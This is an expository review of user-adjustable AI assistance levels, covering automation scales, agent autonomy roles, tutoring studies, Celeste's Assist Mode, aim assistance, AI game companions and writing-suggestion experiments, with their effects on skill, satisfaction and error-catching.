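# User-adjustable levels of AI assistance and their effects on skill, satisfaction and safety

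## Levels of assistance and how their effects are measured

User-adjustable assistance is any arrangement that lets a person decide how much of a task a machine does. A player can slow down a video game, a pilot can switch on the autopilot, and a programmer can hand a piece of work to an AI agent, a program that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions. Engineers have studied such arrangements since the 1970s, at first for remote vehicles and control rooms. Education researchers faced a similar problem with computer tutors, which have to help a stuck pupil without giving away the whole answer. Chatbots and coding agents have since given this choice to many more people. Their choices affect how well they learn a task, how they feel about the work, and how many mistakes go unnoticed.

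### One task at five levels

Suppose a programmer's online shop charges some customers twice. Working alone, she reads the code, finds that a slow payment triggers a second attempt, and corrects it. If she asks for a hint, the assistant points her to the function that handles repeated attempts and leaves the rest to her. If she asks for a proposed fix, it writes the corrected lines, which she can copy, change or ignore. At the next level, it prepares the change and applies it once she approves. With full delegation, she describes the complaint and the assistant repairs the program without her further involvement.

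The level of assistance is the share of the task that the machine does, from none of it to all of it. When a programmer fixes a bug that made customers pay twice, the finished code may be identical at all five levels, but she needs to understand less as the level rises. The understanding she needs probably drops most between the hint and the proposed fix. A proposed fix is solution-revealing help, meaning it contains the answer, so she can use it without finding out why customers paid twice.

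A scale of assistance can have more than five levels. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) divides help for programming students into eight. The lowest level offers only encouragement. Higher levels include a pointer to the relevant concept, a leading question about the next step, a description of the approach in words, a worked example on a different problem, and an outline with the key lines left blank. Only the highest level shows the full solution. Most of these levels would ordinarily be called hints, so two products that both offer hints may differ a good deal in how much thinking they leave to the student.

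### From undersea robots to AI agents

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale of automation became the standard reference. In the version engineers usually reproduce, the computer offers no help at level 1. It lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, recommends one at level 4, and carries out its recommendation at level 5 if the operator approves. At level 6, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. At level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards. It reports only on request at level 8, and only when its own program calls for a report at level 9. At level 10, it acts without regard to the operator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces current classifications of AI agents back to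 this scale through the official levels of driving automation.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. One problem with a single scale is that it doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated the level from the stage of work. They distinguished four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. One assistant might collect the shop's error logs and work out the cause, while the programmer chooses and writes the repair. Another might leave the diagnosis to her and do the typing. Each assistant does about half the job, but the programmer practises different skills with each.

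The stage of a task that is automated also affects what happens when the automation fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people did a simulated control task while the computer performed different functions. Automating the execution of decisions improved performance most while the automation worked, but people who had relied on it for execution recovered worse when it failed. Results were worse when the human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone, so a middle level of assistance isn't necessarily a safe compromise. The study was small and used only one task, but a trade-off between normal performance and recovery is plausible.

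*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes levels by the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argues that developers can choose it separately from capability. To show this, the paper uses the example of a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. It keeps the model, tools and request the same at every level and changes only the user's role.

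| User's role | What happens to the request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | Calling on the agent, or approving its suggestions, before it acts |
| Collaborator | The agent reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data | Taking over work and handing it back, with a shared view of progress |
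| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and revises its plan when the user objects | Giving detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a decision signed off | Approving consequential actions, and setting when the agent must ask |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Reading the activity log and pressing an emergency off switch |

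Users give approval at two of these levels. If an agent needs permission before every action, its user is an operator, however capable the agent is. If it asks only before consequential actions, the user is an approver, who may have seen little of the work that led to the request. The programmer with the faulty shop could be in either position, since "a fix applied after approval" describes both. Feng and colleagues favour the operator and collaborator roles for people who are building skills, and worry that approvers will begin to rubber-stamp requests. They base these views on design arguments and do not test them on users. They also propose certificates that would cap an agent's level.

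### Who sets the level, and where it starts

The designer or experimenter sets a fixed level of assistance, and neither the user nor the system changes it. In adaptable automation, the user sets the level and can change it. For example, an operator at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Lab in the late 1970s could record commands for unscrewing a nut with a mechanical arm, let the computer run them, and take back control of the arm by pulling on the control stick. Adaptive automation changes its own level, for example by taking on more when the user's workload rises. It needs an estimate of how the user is coping, and a bad estimate changes the level at the wrong time.

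Many systems combine user and system control over the level of assistance. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses the term "invocation authority" for the power to change the level, and notes that operator and computer can share it, each suggesting changes for the other to approve. A user can also choose a rule in advance and let the system apply it. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved problems under time pressure with AI help that cost them money. Some pressed a button when they wanted help, while others set a timer that triggered it. The two groups performed about equally well and used similar amounts of help, but their satisfaction differed, and the timer group did not report a loss of agency. People may feel in control of help they did not request each time, provided they chose the setting.

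The default level also influences the choice, since keeping it takes no effort. Chatbots tend to give a lot of help by default. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) graded a language model's replies to students from 0 to 4 by how much help they gave. More than half the replies contained a complete solution to the task, and another 40.3% contained a detailed explanation. Hints, prompts and minimal replies made up less than 5%. Some of this reflects what students asked for, and requests to write something had the highest average score, 3.72. But conceptual questions, which hardly require a complete solution, still averaged 3.38.

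*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency when models could have stayed silent. Language models watched a simulated student reason through a problem and could step in once. They stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. People who played the teacher on a set of brain teasers stepped in later and less often, and they tended to offer a targeted hint, while the models gave the whole solution. A user who wants a hint from a chatbot will therefore often have to ask for one.

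### Skill, satisfaction and safety

The measure of skill is how well a person performs once the assistance is removed, preferably on new problems and after some delay. Performance with assistance measures the person and the machine together. The two results can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, two groups of trainee programmers start out able to fix 40% of a set of bugs. One group then practises with an AI assistant and the other without.

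| Bugs fixed (invented figures) | Before practice | During practice | Later, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI | 40% | 85% | 50% |
| Practised alone | 40% | 60% | 58% |

The assisted group scores 25 points higher than the unassisted group during practice but 8 points lower afterwards. It still improves on its starting point, so a researcher who looked only at that group would call the assistant a success and miss that its members ended up behind the unassisted group.

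Teo and colleagues build the distinction into their scoring. Immediate helpfulness is the average change in the student's score (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) on problems where the teacher stepped in. It came to 0.20, because the interventions turned 25.5% of answers from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. A second measure compares the student's score on a new problem that needs the same skill with the score it gets without having seen the first problem. The interventions brought no reliable gain on this measure. The student was also a language model, so the result is evidence about how the models teach but only weak evidence about how people learn.

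Letting people choose their level of assistance makes its effect on skill harder to measure. The weakest students may ask for the most help, and their low scores later would then partly reflect their initial skill. The cleanest design randomly assigns people either to choose their level or to work at a fixed one, then tests everyone without help.

Satisfaction covers enjoyment, felt competence, autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice) and ownership of the result. Researchers nearly always measure it by questionnaire. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on writing with AI, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how in control they felt, how content they were with the text, and how comfortable they would be publishing it under their own name. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) combined ratings of enjoyment, the outcome and the AI's help into one satisfaction score, and measured autonomy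 and ownership separately.

Satisfaction and perceived control are worth measuring separately. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that 153 chatbot users rated their satisfaction at 4.22 on average but their control at only 3.33, with a modest correlation of 0.32 between the two. A user can be pleased with an answer and still feel little control over the process. Felt competence is also worth measuring separately from skill, because someone who has just finished a task with a lot of help may feel more able than an unassisted test would show.

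Safety here covers how many errors people catch and whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that they rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers can measure both by mixing faulty proposals with sound ones and recording which ones people accept. Suppose a programmer accepts 95 of 100 sound fixes and 70 of 100 faulty ones. She rejects faulty fixes six times as often as sound ones, so she can tell them apart to some degree, but she still accepts most of the faulty ones. A colleague who rejects everything would catch all 100 errors but get no use out of the tool, so researchers need the number of sound fixes accepted to interpret the number of errors caught.

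Over-reliance means accepting or requesting help where it lowers accuracy or learning. Complacency is a narrower term for checking a machine less than its error rate warrants. In control rooms and vehicles, researchers also measure situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening well enough to foresee what comes next. They may make the automation fail on purpose to see how well the operator recovers, as in the 1999 experiment.

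### Two expectations about choice

One view is that users should set the level of assistance because they know best what help they need. The programmer, unlike the tool's designer, knows whether she is trying to learn the payment system or to stop the complaints before the weekend. Self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation, supports this view. In *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2022) hold that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection to others) to thrive. They report that offering choice tends to strengthen intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, while deadlines and close supervision tend to weaken it. People with more intrinsic motivation learn concepts better and solve problems more effectively. If these findings carry over to AI assistance, control over the level should make people happier and, by increasing their motivation,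 more skilled.

Self-determination theory gives only limited support to heavy delegation. Ryan and Deci distinguish autonomy from independence, since people in close relationships can depend on a partner willingly. By extension, a programmer who gladly hands over a whole bug has lost no autonomy. But full delegation removes opportunities to use and extend one's skills, which *Basic Psychological Needs*, a page on the theory's website, ties to competence. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who relied on AI and came to find their work empty and hollow, which it attributes to thwarted autonomy and competence. Project deadlines had left some of them feeling little control over what they did, so AI may not be the only cause.

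The opposite expectation is that users will choose ease now over skill later. It starts from what Koedinger and Aleven, who study computer tutors, call the assistance dilemma, the question of when to give help and when to withhold it. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a learner with little help has to construct the knowledge herself, but may flounder and waste time. More help gives her what she would not have found alone, but may lower her engagement or keep lasting memories from forming. The best amount of help depends on the goal and on what she already knows.

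The dilemma leaves open who should choose the level of help. The case against letting students decide comes from studies of how they ask for help. Aleven and colleagues, in a review that *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) summarises, concluded that students often fail to seek help when they need it, or use it to avoid thinking, for instance by requesting hints until the answer appears. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) draws on the same line of work to focus on the effort of getting help. If help takes too little effort, students overuse answers, and if it takes too much, they give up the chance to repair a mistake. On this account, the design of the help button may contribute as much to a bad choice of level as the student's character does.

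The two expectations agree about how people will feel, at least in the short run, but differ about how they will do on the later test without help. If users know best which level suits them, those who control the level should do at least as well on that test as those with a sensible fixed level. If they choose whatever is easiest, they should do better during practice and worse afterwards, as the assisted trainees did in the invented example. A low score on that test matters only for someone who wanted the skill. The programmer who needed to stop the double charges and never meant to learn the payment system may have chosen well by delegating, provided that somebody checked the fix.

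## Celeste and its Assist Mode

*Celeste* is a 2018 platform game in which the player runs and jumps through obstacle courses. It is hard by default, but its Assist Mode lets players make it easier in several separate ways. The game became a standard example in the long dispute over whether hard games should have easy modes. The skill it teaches has little use elsewhere, so a player who takes a lot of help won't miss it at work. But some people play hard games to get better at them, and help could defeat their purpose.

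The player controls Madeline, a young woman with anxiety and depression who is climbing a mountain. She can run, jump, cling to walls until her stamina runs out, and dash once in mid-air before she has to land. Each chapter is a series of rooms with spikes, pits and moving platforms. When Madeline dies, the player restarts the room. Game Wisdom's *Celeste is a Game of Many Ups and Some Downs* rates the main route as medium to hard, harder than the Mario games but slightly easier than the notoriously difficult *Super Meat Boy*. Players who want more of a challenge can collect strawberries in hard-to-reach places or try a harder "B-side" of each chapter.

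### What players can change

Pixel Poppers' *Assist Mode is great; I’d like a Forgive Mode too*, a player's blog post, goes through the five main settings.

| Setting | Choices | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Game speed | 100% down to 50%, in steps of 10 points | More time for every action |
| Stamina | Normal or infinite | Madeline can cling to walls for ever |
| Air dashes | Normal (usually one), two or infinite | She can cross wider gaps without landing |
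| Invincibility | Off or on | She walks through hazards and bounces out of pits |
| Chapter skip | Any chapter | The player moves on without finishing it |

A later update added Dash Assist, which, as Superjump explains, effectively pauses the game while the player aims a dash. Players can change the difficulty settings at any time, according to the Family Gaming Database, and Giant Bomb notes that they can still earn every achievement.

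The speed setting gives the player more time to press each button. If a jump allows 0.2 seconds for the press at full speed, it allows 0.22 seconds at 90% speed and 0.4 seconds at 50%. The player still has to press the same buttons in the same order.

Pixel Poppers divides the challenge of each room into working out a route and carrying it out. Slowing the game down mainly helps with carrying it out. Extra dashes and stamina change which routes are possible, and in some rooms they remove the puzzle. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made a similar distinction between deciding and doing in their description of automation. A player who likes planning a route but is slow at the controls can reduce the speed and keep the puzzle, whereas a single easy setting might well weaken both challenges.

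Players using Assist Mode still control Madeline themselves, whereas some AI helpers can play for the user. With invincibility and infinite dashes, players can fly her through almost any room. Only the chapter skip lets them pass a chapter without playing it.

Even with Assist Mode off, Celeste gives players a level of assistance that its designers chose. *Celeste & Forgiveness*, by Maddy Makes Games, lists small allowances that players may never notice. For example, Madeline can still jump for a moment after she leaves a ledge, and if the player holds the jump button slightly too early, she jumps on landing.

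### From Cheat Mode to Assist Mode

Maddy Thorson, the game's director, at first opposed the mode more than anyone else on her team. In Wireframe's *The new normal*, she recalls that it "felt like a betrayal of the precious experience I was designing". She changed her mind after watching people of different skill levels play much of the game. The team chose assists, which change the rules but not the levels, because the usual easy, normal and hard settings would have required them to redesign and retest every level for each difficulty.

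Thorson had also followed the arguments about *Cuphead*, a difficult 2017 shooting game with a "Simple" mode. According to the Game Maker's Toolkit video essay *What Makes Celeste's Assist Mode Special*, Simple mode cuts whole phases out of the boss fights, and players have to beat every boss on the normal setting before they can fight the last one. Thorson wanted to give players more control than that. Her team first called the result Cheat Mode, but in Vice's *Why The Very Hard ‘Celeste’ is Perfectly Fine With You* she explains that the name felt "judgmental". After several discussions, they settled on Assist Mode. She still thought it "breaks the game" from a designer's point of view, but accepted this to give more people a good experience.

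Players read a short introduction before they can turn the mode on. In the original version of this text, the developers wrote, "We believe that its difficulty is essential to the experience." They recommended playing without Assist Mode the first time. They added that every player is different and hoped the mode would let people enjoy the game if its difficulty made it inaccessible to them. Game Maker's Toolkit praises this wording for making clear how the designers intended the game to be played. Its presenter concluded that Assist Mode was not for him and finished the game without it.

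The same wording put other people off. Clint Lexa is a speedrunner, someone who tries to finish games as fast as possible, and plays with one hand because of a condition that weakens one side of the body. Floritechn's *The Small However Necessary Change 'Celeste' Made to Its Celebrated Help Mode* (2019), a reworded copy of an article by the journalist Patrick Klepek, reports that Lexa objected to the idea of an intended way to play. Lexa thought it made people feel insulted for needing help, and knew of some who had decided not to play the game because of it.

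Lexa and the narrative designer Kathy Jones proposed a new introduction, and the developers adopted it with minor changes in 2019. The new version leaves out the claim that the difficulty is essential and the advice to start without help. The developers now describe the game as meant to be challenging and rewarding, and offer Assist Mode to players who can't get that experience from the default settings. They had already dropped another discouragement, an icon that marked the saved game of anyone who used the mode.

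The old text offered assistance as an easier game for people who could not manage the proper one, while the new text gives a different reason for it. Lexa argues that many people who use assists find the game at least as hard as others do without them, so the help brings them closer to what the designers intended. Advice to start at the default level may stop people from taking help they don't need, but it can also discourage those who need help from using it.

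### The dispute over easy modes

Many reviewers welcomed the mode because it let more people play. New Normative's *Celeste’s Assist Mode Brings Welcome Accessibility Options* (2018) mentions players who have a disability, less skill or little free time. In *Assist Mode*, the YouTube critic Samuel Gronseth explains that separate controls are better than one easy setting because players can loosen the rule that shuts them out and keep the rest of the challenge.

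Gronseth reaches this view even though he believes people should experience a work as its makers intended. He compares taking the challenge out of a game to taking the pictures out of a film. A sighted person who only listened to a film would miss most of the director's work, but a blind person can follow it only by listening. Gronseth thinks experiencing a work at all matters more than experiencing it exactly as intended.

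His argument is less useful to someone who can play *Celeste* as designed but doesn't enjoy it. In Tampere University's *Too Steep a Hill to Die on*, a player describes dying more than 350 times in the first level. The player had no disability and was making progress, but resented most of the effort. Madeline climbs the mountain because it is difficult, so a player who struggles may understand her better. The essay leaves open whether an easier version could be as fulfilling, and ends with the player deciding to try Assist Mode.

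Game designers have answered the question differently for different games. *Darkest Dungeon*'s developers told Wireframe that the game, in which losses are permanent, was not for everyone. They let players switch off one unpopular rule but labelled the original settings as the intended ones. For two years of testing, Greg Lobanov, who directed *Chicory*, resisted letting players skip its boss fights. He then found that players who skipped them could still follow the story.

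The work required to make help also affects what designers offer. Corey Martin considered a series of increasingly direct hints for his puzzle game *Bonfire Peaks*, but he would have had to write and translate them for a couple of hundred puzzles. On the PlayStation 5, he provided videos of the full solutions instead, partly because they took less work to make than good hints.

Pixel Poppers complains that Assist Mode adjusts the difficulty of *Celeste* but not the punishment for failing. The later rooms are long, and a player who misses the last jump has to repeat all the earlier ones. The blogger wanted to restart from the last safe platform, but no setting allowed it. Invincibility was the nearest substitute, so the blogger turned it on to get back to the point of failure and then turned it off to try the jump again.

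After a while this became tedious, and the blogger left invincibility on. Without the risk of dying, the other limits seemed hardly worth respecting, and halfway through the game the blogger was flying through every level to see the story. Choice helps only if the designer has provided the level the user needs, and although this looks like the drift towards ease that critics of user choice expect, the blogger had wanted to quit and blames the lack of a suitable intermediate setting.

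The design analyst Josh Bycer thinks that Assist Mode and the level design conflict, and that *Celeste* is less accessible to newcomers than its reputation suggests. This may be because Thorson chose not to change the levels. At half speed, a player still needs to know how to combine a wall jump with a dash to clear a room built for experienced players. Invincibility lets a beginner pass the room without learning the combination. Easier levels could have taught it gradually, but would have taken far more work to build.

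### Difficulty and access barriers

Martinez, Froehlich and Fogarty (2024), in *Playing on Hard Mode*, interviewed thirteen disabled players about how they find games, judge whether they can play them, and adapt them. They use the term "access difficulty" to describe the barriers these players meet along the way, and relate it to the difficulty designers create on purpose.

One participant has limited use of his left hand after a stroke, and plays with foot pedals and a modified one-handed controller. A jump that needs exact timing is hard for most people, and practice makes it easier. If the jump also needs two hands, practice may never make it possible for him. A designer can defend requiring exact timing without defending the need for two hands, though critics of easy modes don't always separate these kinds of difficulty.

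The thirteen players also had different needs. Some were blind, and slowing a game down does little for someone who can't see the obstacles. Another avoided games with a lot of visual motion because it triggered symptoms of a chronic illness. Martinez and colleagues recommend optional features and more customisation, which fits the praise for Assist Mode's separate controls. Their sample is too small to show how common each need is.

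### Aiming assistance and later skill

Reviews and interviews show what people thought of Assist Mode, but not whether they played better or worse after turning it off. *Celeste* had sold 1.7 million copies by January 2025, yet its developers don't appear to have published how many players used the mode or which settings they chose.

The best evidence on later skill comes from shooting games, because many console titles quietly help players aim. The guidance hypothesis, from research on how people learn movements, holds that learners who practise with a lot of guidance come to depend on it and do worse once it is gone. *Does Helping Hurt?* (Gutwin, Vicencio-Moreira and Mandryk, 2016) tested whether aiming assistance has this effect.

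Aiming assistance makes targets easier to hit. Under Fitts's law, the time a person needs to reach a target rises with an index of difficulty, which in its original form is log₂(2*A*/*W*), where *A* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. A target 800 pixels away and 50 pixels wide has an index of 5. If the game treats it as 100 pixels wide, the index falls to 4. A game can enlarge a target in this way by counting a larger area around the crosshair as a hit, or by bending bullets towards a nearby opponent.

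Gutwin and colleagues compared two groups playing a first-person shooter, one with aiming assistance and one without. *Aim Assistance in Video Games*, a 2025 review by Kostic, Kisic and colleagues, reports that assistance improved performance and made players feel more competent. Once the researchers removed it, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had improved.

The result is evidence against the expectation that help during practice worsens later performance. It doesn't prove that the groups learned equally well, because a study can miss a modest difference, especially with few participants. The study also compared playing with help to playing without it, so it can't show what happens when players choose their own level of help and may raise it whenever they struggle.

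One possible explanation is that most aiming assistance compensates only for small errors. The player still has to spot an opponent, move the crosshair and fire, so she practises most of the skill. Some games offer target lock, which snaps the crosshair onto the nearest opponent at the press of a button. Players would aim much less with target lock, and might well learn less. By the same reasoning, players should learn more about jumping from *Celeste* at 80% speed than from *Celeste* with invincibility, but nobody seems to have tested this.

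Aiming assistance can also make a game more enjoyable for people who aren't receiving it. Vicencio-Moreira (2016), in *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games*, ran five studies of ways to help the weaker player in a match. A first attempt did not make realistic matches closer, but later versions did, even between players of very different skill. Both strong and weak players enjoyed the game more with these later versions. Kostic and colleagues describe a related system, a form of adaptive automation, that helped whichever player was behind.

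### Menus, built-in choices and automatic difficulty

*How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) tested whether players are better off choosing the difficulty or leaving it to the game. In the first experiment, 40 people steered a bird as high as they could in one-minute rounds. Each of them tried three ways of setting the difficulty. One was an ordinary menu with five levels. In another, players chose within the game by picking a rocket boost for take-off, and a bigger boost brought a harder round. In the automatic version, the game set the difficulty from their recent results.

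The second experiment repeated the comparison with 18 people playing an adapted version of *fl0w*, a commercial game in which a small organism eats its way through layers of water. When the choice was built into the game, players ate a red piece to move to a harder layer or a blue piece to move to an easier one. They rated their experience on five-point scales after each arrangement.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Built-in choice | Menu | Automatic |
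|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, bird game | 3.07 | 2.90 | 2.68 |
| Autonomy, *fl0w* | 3.06 | 3.17 | 2.84 |
| Enjoyment, bird game | 3.34 | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| Enjoyment, *fl0w* | 3.67 | 3.82 | 3.64 |

Players felt more autonomous when they could choose, as self-determination theory predicts. In the bird game, the reliable difference was between the built-in choice and the automatic version, and in *fl0w* it was between the menu and the automatic version. Enjoyment and players' sense of competence hardly changed.

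Some players of the bird game started easy and worked upwards, others kept to the middle, and a few chose at random. In interviews, three in four players said they liked being able to change the settings, but only 22 of the 40 clearly said they had noticed their choices making a difference. If many players could hardly feel the effect of their choice, that may help explain why it didn't affect their enjoyment.

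In *fl0w*, choosing the difficulty during play took more effort than using the menu and was more frustrating than automatic adjustment, probably because players had to chase the right piece of food. *Celeste* avoids this problem by putting its settings in a menu.

Both experiments used short, casual games, and the automatic version adapted to each player. Neither compared letting players choose the difficulty with a fixed difficulty that was far too hard. That comparison matters most for someone who can't get through a room of *Celeste* at full speed, because they would probably stop playing if they couldn't slow the game down.

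## Satisfaction with different amounts of AI help in games, puzzles and writing

An AI helper can take over the controls, unlike Assist Mode in *Celeste*, so a player could hand over a single move, a puzzle or the whole game. Three experiments, two with puzzles and one with short essays, measured how people felt about different amounts of AI help. Most people who tried an AI companion in a puzzle game liked having some help but disliked watching it do everything. Writers were less satisfied with AI suggestions than without them, even when the suggestions improved the text.

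### One puzzle, four amounts of help

In *What Can I Do for You*, Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026) studied how much an AI companion should do in a virtual-reality game. The player opens a door by pushing five coloured stones onto circles of the same colour. The companion is a character in the same space that runs on the language model GPT-4, responds to speech, and can walk somewhere or push a stone. In a pilot test, it carried out 46 of 48 spoken commands correctly at the first attempt.

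Each of the 24 participants played the game in four modes, in an order that varied between groups. After each mode, they rated their workload, including mental demand, physical demand and effort. They also answered eleven questions about the experience, including how much they enjoyed it and how free they felt to play in their own way.

| Mode | What the companion does | Workload (0 to 20) | Experience (higher is better) |
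|---|---|---|---|
| Single Play | Nothing | 7.23 | 5.47 |
| User Control | Pushes stones when the player tells it to | 5.59 | 6.16 |
| Discussion | Proposes a plan, then shares the work | 5.06 | 5.89 |
| Agent Play | Solves the whole puzzle alone | 3.69 | 2.61 |

Agent Play took the least effort but gave by far the worst experience, scoring 2.86 points below playing alone. User Control, where the AI helped on command, scored 0.69 points above playing alone. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. Discussion did not differ significantly from User Control in workload or experience, so the study can't show whether players prefer giving orders or planning together. Discussion also didn't give a significantly better experience than playing alone. All other differences between modes in the table were significant.

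Players reported less physical demand with the companion in User Control and Discussion than when they played alone, but their mental demand did not fall significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that coordinating with the companion took mental effort, which offset some of the effort it saved. One player, for example, tried to move a stone and found that the companion had blocked the way with another.

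Agent Play scored low partly because some questions were about satisfying challenge and a sense of mastery, which a person with nothing to do can hardly report. But players also enjoyed the mode less, and they even rated the game's sights and sounds lower, although it was the same game. Their boredom may have lowered all their ratings. Agent Play also removed all interaction with the companion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more help from the effect of being left out.

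Zhang and colleagues then interviewed the participants, sorted them by their gaming habits, and compared their favourite modes.

| Type of player | User Control | Discussion | Single Play | Agent Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-oriented (9) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive (5) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrative (8) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Social (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Task-oriented players mainly wanted to finish, and one complained that he or she could have completed the game in the time the discussion took. Most story-oriented players enjoyed the conversation, and some wanted the companion to have a backstory or more facial expressions. These groups are too small to support conclusions about players in general. The companion also took 3 to 5 seconds to reply in Discussion, compared with 1 to 3 in User Control, so a faster model might make Discussion more popular.

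One participant said that Agent Play was "more like an experience or guidance than a game", but wanted an AI to do the repetitive daily tasks in *Genshin Impact*, an online role-playing game. Players may therefore welcome letting an AI fully take over the parts of a game they regard as chores. The experiment couldn't test this because its short puzzle had no chores.

### Sony's Ghost Player

Sony's international patent application for an "AI-generated ghost player", filed in September 2024 and published in April 2025, describes an AI-controlled double of the player's character. Players could choose between two main modes, which Video Games Chronicle's *Sony AI patent will see PlayStation games play themselves* illustrates with the adventure series *Uncharted*. In Guide Mode, a ghost of the hero would show how to solve a puzzle, and the player would then solve it. In Complete Mode, the AI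 would finish the section for the player.

In the application, Sony makes a commercial case for the design, arguing that players who aren't experts often quit complicated games and that searching the internet for help takes time (GamesRadar+, *Sony worries games have become "very complicated"*). The player could switch the ghost on and off, and could limit it to the main story, fighting or exploration. Tech4Gamers' *Sony Patents To Create AI Ghost Players* adds that players could also create their own mode.

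Under User Control in the virtual-reality study, the player worked out the solution and the companion pushed the stones. Guide Mode reverses these roles, with the AI supplying the solution and the player carrying it out. The popularity of User Control is therefore weak evidence about whether players would like Guide Mode, especially in games where finding the solution is most of the fun.

Complete Mode is closer to Agent Play, but the player would use it when stuck and then resume playing. Getting past one bad section with its help might feel very different from watching an AI play the whole game.

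Ghost Player is still a patent filing, not a product. Video Games Chronicle found no evidence that Sony plans to use it, and notes that companies often file patents they never use. Sony has since sought protection for related ideas. In August, Parker (2026) reported in *New Sony AI Patent Would Let You Sell Your Player Data* on an AI that would do repetitive parts of games for players, who could sell their own gameplay data to train it.

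*Sony patents AI that plays your game while you eat dinner* (Takahashi, November 2026) describes a separate patent that comes closer to adjustable delegation. The player would select tasks and press an "AI play" button, and could take back the controller at any time. Sony would train a separate AI for each quest or scene and keep only those that played about as well as an average person. A panel would show which tasks the AI could do fully, partly or not at all. Sony does not appear to have released a product based on any of these designs.

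### A help button and a timer

Satisfaction may also depend on how help starts. In the button-and-timer experiment from *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, 66 participants solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a red car can leave. Participants started each puzzle with a budget of $3, which fell by 1 cent per second and 5 cents per AI move. Their bonus depended on how much was left.

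The researchers randomly assigned 22 people to each of three groups. One group had no help in the five main puzzles. The second had a button, and chose how many moves the AI would make each time they pressed it. The third group set a timer before each puzzle, for example to get five moves after ten seconds without activity. Selecting or moving a car restarted the timer. Both assisted groups had the same AI, a search program that always found the shortest solution from the current position, and could stop it while it was moving.

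All three groups got about equally far with the puzzles. The assisted groups wasted fewer moves but had to pay for the AI's moves. In puzzles where they used help, the button group bought an average of 24 moves and the timer group bought 21, which cost more than a third of the budget. The timer group finished with significantly less money than the unassisted group. The button group also finished with less, but that difference was just short of significant.

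The two assisted groups probably performed alike because they got help at similar moments. People in the button group usually pressed the button after a long pause, longer than about 92% of the gaps between their other actions. In the timer group, a long pause triggered the help automatically. Help arrived after an average of 7.3 seconds of inactivity with the timer and 4.7 seconds with the button. At 1 cent a second, the extra wait cost less than 3 cents each time.

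The timer group nevertheless rated the AI higher on all five scales in the final questionnaire.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Button | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and effectiveness | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Quality and sufficiency of help | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Competence and reliability | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Teamwork | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| How understandable the AI was | 4.0 | 4.5 |

None of these differences was significant before adjustment. The first two became significant after the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or for how far they had got, but not after adjusting for the money left. Such adjustments can mislead, because the way help started may have affected how much people used. With five ratings and three adjustments for each, the researchers also had many chances to find a difference. The timer's advantage is therefore plausible but far from certain.

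The proposed explanation is that people with a button must solve the puzzle while also repeatedly judging whether they need help and whether it is worth using. People with a timer make that decision once, before the puzzle starts, and later help can then seem well timed. One person in the timer group described it as "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely", although the AI was moving the cars itself. Some people in the button group wanted an AI that would step in when they were struggling, and one person in the timer group would have preferred a button.

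Price may also have contributed to the difference. People chose to buy help each time they pressed the button, which could have made them judge it more harshly. If so, the difference might shrink or disappear when help is free.

Both groups had trouble understanding what the AI was doing. Its moves were always part of a shortest solution, but some people thought they were random, and one suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. Several asked for explanations so they could carry on from where the AI stopped. More help may not make people more satisfied if they can't understand the AI's moves.

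### Suggestions for writers

Essay writing is a different test because the writer cares about the finished text as well as the process. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) asked 131 people to write three argumentative texts of at least 250 words each: one alone, one with next-sentence suggestions and one with next-paragraph suggestions. Pressing a key showed up to five suggestions from GPT-3, a much weaker model than those of 2026. Writers could accept or edit one, or ignore them all.

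Two people graded the texts, and the writers rated their satisfaction with the result and their sense of ownership.

| Change compared with writing alone | Next-sentence suggestions | Next-paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Text quality (scale of 1 to 7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writing speed | No significant change | Roughly a sixth faster |
| Satisfaction (scale of 1 to 20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Ownership (scale of 1 to 20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |

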